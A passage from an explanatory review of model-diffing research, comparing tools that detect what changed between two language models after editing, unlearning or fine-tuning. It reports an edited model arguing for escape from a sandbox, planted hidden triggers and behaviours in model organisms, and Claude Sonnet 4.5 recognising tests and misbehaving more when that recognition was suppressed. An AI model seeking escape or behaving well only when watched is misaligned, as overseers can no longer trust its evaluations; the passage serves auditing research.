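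Similar caution applies to the most alarming result of knowledge editing, which has far weaker support than the drift towards Albania. According to one hypothesis, M1 treated a sandbox (a closed environment for running an AI safely) as a technical safety measure, whereas M2 described it as imprisonment and more often argued for escape. The AUC was 0.584, close to the lowest value accepted, and the cross-context AUC was 0.49, about chance. The second figure doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a difference in attitudes to sandboxes needn't appear in answers about art, but it is evidence against a general shift in M2's character. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about two of the 41 accepted Persona hypotheses could be false, most likely among the weakest.

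Results also depend on the verifier. For knowledge editing, Qwen accepted an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt bank, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 14 and GPT-5 nano 17. For unlearning, the total across all three banks was ten with Qwen, one with Gemini and two with GPT-5 nano. The researchers reply that all three verifiers ranked the interventions in the same order and that Qwen was generally the best at telling the models apart. This is a reasonable defence, because a poor verifier that isn't told which model wrote an answer is much more likely to miss real differences than to create false ones. Still, someone using only Gemini would have concluded that the unlearning had almost no side effects.

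Repeating a run changed the average AUC very little, with differences between runs explaining 0.02% of the variation. But the proposer wrote new hypotheses every time, so different runs could find different things. The number of hypotheses accepted for editing on Persona averaged 41, with a standard deviation of 12.

A real difference can also fail the test because the proposer swaps the two models when describing it. On TruthfulQA, some hypotheses were ambiguous about which model made which kind of error, and the verifier then separated the models in the wrong direction. The test only checks whether the AUC is above 0.5, so the pipeline discards these cases.

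Pope and colleagues recommend using the pipeline alongside existing tests to audit a model after an intervention, but not to monitor a model in use. They warn that it examines typical answers, so it may miss failures that are rare or that only a hostile user would provoke. It also covers only single answers, not conversations. Their main reservation is that the prompt bank is fixed, since prompts from Persona and TruthfulQA alone would have revealed almost nothing about the unlearned model. They suggest replacing the fixed bank with a search that chooses further prompts where the two models already seem to differ.

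## Other tools for comparing models, and what they find and miss

Other researchers besides Pope and colleagues also build such tools, under the name "model diffing", which means studying what changed between two models rather than one model alone. Some of their tools compare answers to a fixed set of prompts, while others generate their own prompts or compare the numbers inside the models.

### Fixed prompts

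People who use several chatbots can often tell which one wrote an answer from its tone or layout. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) aims to put these impressions into words and measure them. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to five prompts at a time and suggests scales, such as formal to friendly. Two other models then judge which answer lies further along each scale. Like the verifier in Zhong's system, they judge every pair in both orders. VibeCheck then collects the answers that its scales attribute to the wrong model and asks GPT-4o for new scales to separate them.

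On real conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the scales were 80% accurate at identifying which model wrote an answer and 61% accurate at identifying which answer people preferred. Dunlap and colleagues also checked VibeCheck against a list of ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones, which came from an earlier study in which 200 people compared the two. VibeCheck found most of the differences but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that it sticks to the literal question. Dunlap and colleagues suspect the proposer is responsible, since a GPT model may be bad at detecting weaknesses it shares with ChatGPT.

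*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing hypotheses. One is a language-model pipeline based on VibeCheck. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences between two answers to the same prompt, then clusters these descriptions and summarises each cluster in one sentence. Pope's 2023 procedure clustered the answers themselves rather than descriptions of their differences.

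The other pipeline, adapted from Jiang and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder. While a language model processes a text, its state at each token is a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild these lists from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as the symbols used to draw a table. The pipeline passes both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how often each feature is active in each set of answers. Gemini then turns the features whose frequencies differ most into hypotheses. The pipeline needs activations only from the third model, so it also works on models whose parameters are private.

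Both pipelines used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Kempf and colleagues held back another 500 for testing. For each held-out prompt, a judging model received a hypothesis and both answers, and decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly or that neither did. This gives two measures:

frequency = pairs where the judge chose an answer / all pairs

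accuracy = pairs where the judge chose the predicted model's answer / pairs where it chose an answer

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.10, and so does one that the judge sees in every pair but attributes to the right model only 55% of the time. These behaviours would mean very different things to someone checking a model for safety.

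Kempf and colleagues first tested the pipelines on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known odd behaviour. One was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. They also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a September 2025 preview, without having been told what to expect. The table gives some results from the language-model pipeline.

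| Changed model | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| | Often states things that are false or unsupported | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini preview | Uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| | Uses clear formatting, headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The 3.4% frequency represents only 17 of the 500 pairs, but the judge chose the fine-tuned model in all 17. If each choice were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 131,000 attempts. Length doesn't explain the finding either, because the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens against the original's 496, which left it less room to say anything harmful. The combined score would have been 0.03 for harmful advice and 0.73 for shorter answers, so a user who sorted by it could easily have overlooked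 the harmful advice.

The autoencoder pipeline also found the harmful advice, describing it as simplified or overconfident, but it didn't report the change in length. Some of its descriptions were odd mixtures, such as that the fine-tuned model used more connecting words, like "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions.

For Gemini, both pipelines reported more tables and headings in the preview. Kempf and colleagues checked this by counting, without a judging model. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented these changes, so the finding was new, but it was not important. A panel of three language models rated the hypothesis about tables 1 out of 5 for interest, the lowest possible rating. The hypotheses were also less accurate than those for the fine-tuned model organisms,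 averaging 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the autoencoder pipeline, compared with more than 87% for both on the model organisms.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for narrow contexts in which one model predicts text better than another, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measured how far apart 32 models' answers to 10,000 prompts were, and found that newer models from different companies were closer together. These distances don't describe what differs between the models.

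### Agents that write their own prompts

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published "diffing agents", which choose their own prompts instead of using a fixed bank. The agent is a language model with up to ten turns. In each turn, it can send prompts to both models and request up to five answers from each. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, test any suspected difference on new prompts and look for counterexamples. If the difference fails these tests, the agent must report that it found none.

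The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, each time starting from a different ordinary request, such as a question about the capital of Australia. The agent reported a difference in nearly every run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the three most interesting differences for each pair.

One finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to give instructions for making weapons, even though the user hadn't mentioned self-harm, whereas Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user had. Another was that Gemini 3 Flash, asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names and included women. Gemini 3 Flash was also better at writing text of an exact length, such as 41 characters, a skill that few prompts in a general collection would test.

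These are selected examples, and the team only spot-checked its findings. The agents seldom reported a difference when the team had them compare a model with an identical copy of itself, but when two models do differ, an agent can still misdescribe the difference or exaggerate how widely it applies.

Diffing agents judge their own evidence, often from a few answers to prompts they chose after seeing earlier results. Madras and colleagues give a reason to worry about this, because the unreliable methods in their tests included an investigator agent that judged its own findings. They tested it on single models, with questions such as when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, so their figures don't transfer directly to comparisons of two models.

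Madras and colleagues address this problem by using half the queries to find patterns and half to test them on new answers. They then apply a correction that treats evidence as a bet. Each hypothesis starts with a stake of 1, which grows when new answers support it and shrinks when they don't. If there is no real pattern, the expected stake never exceeds 1, even if the agent chooses when to stop collecting answers. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% among ten hypotheses, the basic version of the correction accepts a single hypothesis only if its stake reaches 100, but accepts all ten if each stake reaches 10.

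This brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target on average, but it also cut true discoveries by 36%. Madras and colleagues recovered some of this loss with DISCO, which sets the threshold by the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested instead of a maximum fixed beforehand. Google DeepMind also expects fewer false positives if the agent proposes hypotheses in one run and tests them in another.

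The DeepMind team tested whether agents could find a known difference by giving one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, called a trigger. The instruction was one of three: reply in French, never use the letter "e" or write in British English. The seven triggers ranged from a prompt in English, which was true of all 50 seeds, to a prompt that mentions an animal (four seeds) or contains spelling errors (none). Full descriptions of the behaviour and the trigger earned half a point each, and a description that was too narrow earned a quarter.

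One agent earned full marks for reporting that a model answered short English prompts in French, even though it put the limit at around 175 characters and the real rule was under 30 words. Agents were generally much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger, but the team warns that this may reflect its choice of behaviours and triggers. The weakness would matter in an audit, because someone who knows what a model does but not when can't tell which users it will affect.

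A further experiment compared the agents with a nearly identical auditor that could question only one model. Because a single-model auditor often noticed blatant behaviours, the team used subtler ones, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. The agents with access to both models almost always scored higher. In one case, the indentation changed only when a prompt mentioned animals. One agent reported the two-space indentation but not its link to animals. The single-model auditor reported instead that the model named nearly every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, which may well be true but wasn't the planted change. Two-space indentation is normal, so it seems suspicious only when compared with the output of a model that uses four.

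### The Gemma model that assumes its user is female

Google DeepMind and Kempf's team both tested their tools on the same model organism. It is a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. If someone asks what to wear to a wedding, for example, the model gives an answer meant for a woman. None of the tools found this assumption.

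Both methods found other changes. Kempf and colleagues' language-model pipeline reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers (97.3% accuracy, 83.0% frequency), repeated itself (94.1% and 13.6%) and invented facts (72.0% and 26.5%). DeepMind's agents also reported shorter, plainer answers, and reported that the model no longer identified itself as an AI when users raised safety issues and wrote code without the usual formatting. The two teams used different prompts and both found shorter answers, which suggests that at least this change is a real side effect.

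Kempf and colleagues investigated why their pipelines had missed the planted trait. The training had worked, since the model showed the trait on its makers' own prompts. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the two models didn't differ significantly. They got the same result with 513 prompts that seemed especially suitable, selected from nearly 20,000.

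At a rate of 7% on 57 prompts, the trait would appear in about four of the 1,000 answers, and the original model would show it about as often, so no method could have detected it from those answers. The judging model was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", and it classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

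This explains the failure on fixed prompts, but it explains the agents' failure less well, because they were free to ask about weddings. One of their seeds asked the model to make fun of the user's outfit. DeepMind's explanation is that the model organism was a poor test. The team suspects that training leaves many such models "slightly 'lobotomized'", with side effects more noticeable than the intended behaviour. The agent's design probably made this worse, because each run ends when the agent has confirmed one difference, and a large change in length is much easier to confirm than an assumption about gender.

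DeepMind is right that the result is weak evidence about whether agents could find the trait in an otherwise unchanged model. But real interventions have side effects too, and more obvious changes could hide an important one. Researchers could get an agent to look further by listing the differences already found and asking for others, much as VibeCheck does with the answers it can't explain.

### Comparing the models' internals

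Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed the gender assumption. It might show up in the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which can shift without changing the token it produces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares these probabilities and reports that they can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. But results may depend on the models. When Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which the two Gemini versions disagreed most, they found mainly differences in formatting and wording.

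Another approach compares activations with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary note. Researchers pass the same texts through models A and B and train one dictionary to rebuild the activations of both. Each feature has two patterns, one for each model, and the size of a pattern shows how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that model's activations. If the sizes are a and b, the feature's relative size for model A is:

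R = a / (a + b)

An R of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and an R near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. Training favours shared features because they reduce the error in rebuilding both models' activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B in this way, and even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

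Earlier crosscoder studies had mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the method to models with different architectures, which matters because a new release often has a new architecture. They also reserved some features for each model and prevented these from contributing to the other. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one but usually produced more false positives.

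In Qwen, the method found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and in Llama, one for American exceptionalism. The researchers tested these features by strengthening or weakening them while the model wrote. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Steering Llama in the corresponding direction had almost no effect.

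Jiralerspong and Bricken expected political differences because of earlier work. A better example of an unexpected discovery is a feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, though it invented most of the content.

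Most of the features that the method labels exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it for initial screening, followed by tests such as steering. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four, and features for narrower subjects, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares a standard model with one that uses only part of its network for each token, found no clear division between shared and exclusive features.

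Crosscoders may be less suitable for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, the comparison that matters most after an intervention. Jiralerspong and Bricken's method performed poorly at this in preliminary experiments. One possible cause, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a concept it already had. A crosscoder can't currently distinguish this from a new concept, so it may report a difference where the model has learned nothing new.

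An ordinary sparse autoencoder is simpler than a crosscoder and may work better here. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why* describes training one on the changed model alone, or on the difference between the two models' activations. Both approaches found many more features specific to the changed model than a crosscoder did. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a more direct method, in which a network trained to describe activations in words is used to describe what fine-tuning changed.

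Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite this work, which appears in the model's 2025 system card, a safety report. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. They were active when researchers gave the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When these features were suppressed, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended on recognising that it was being tested.
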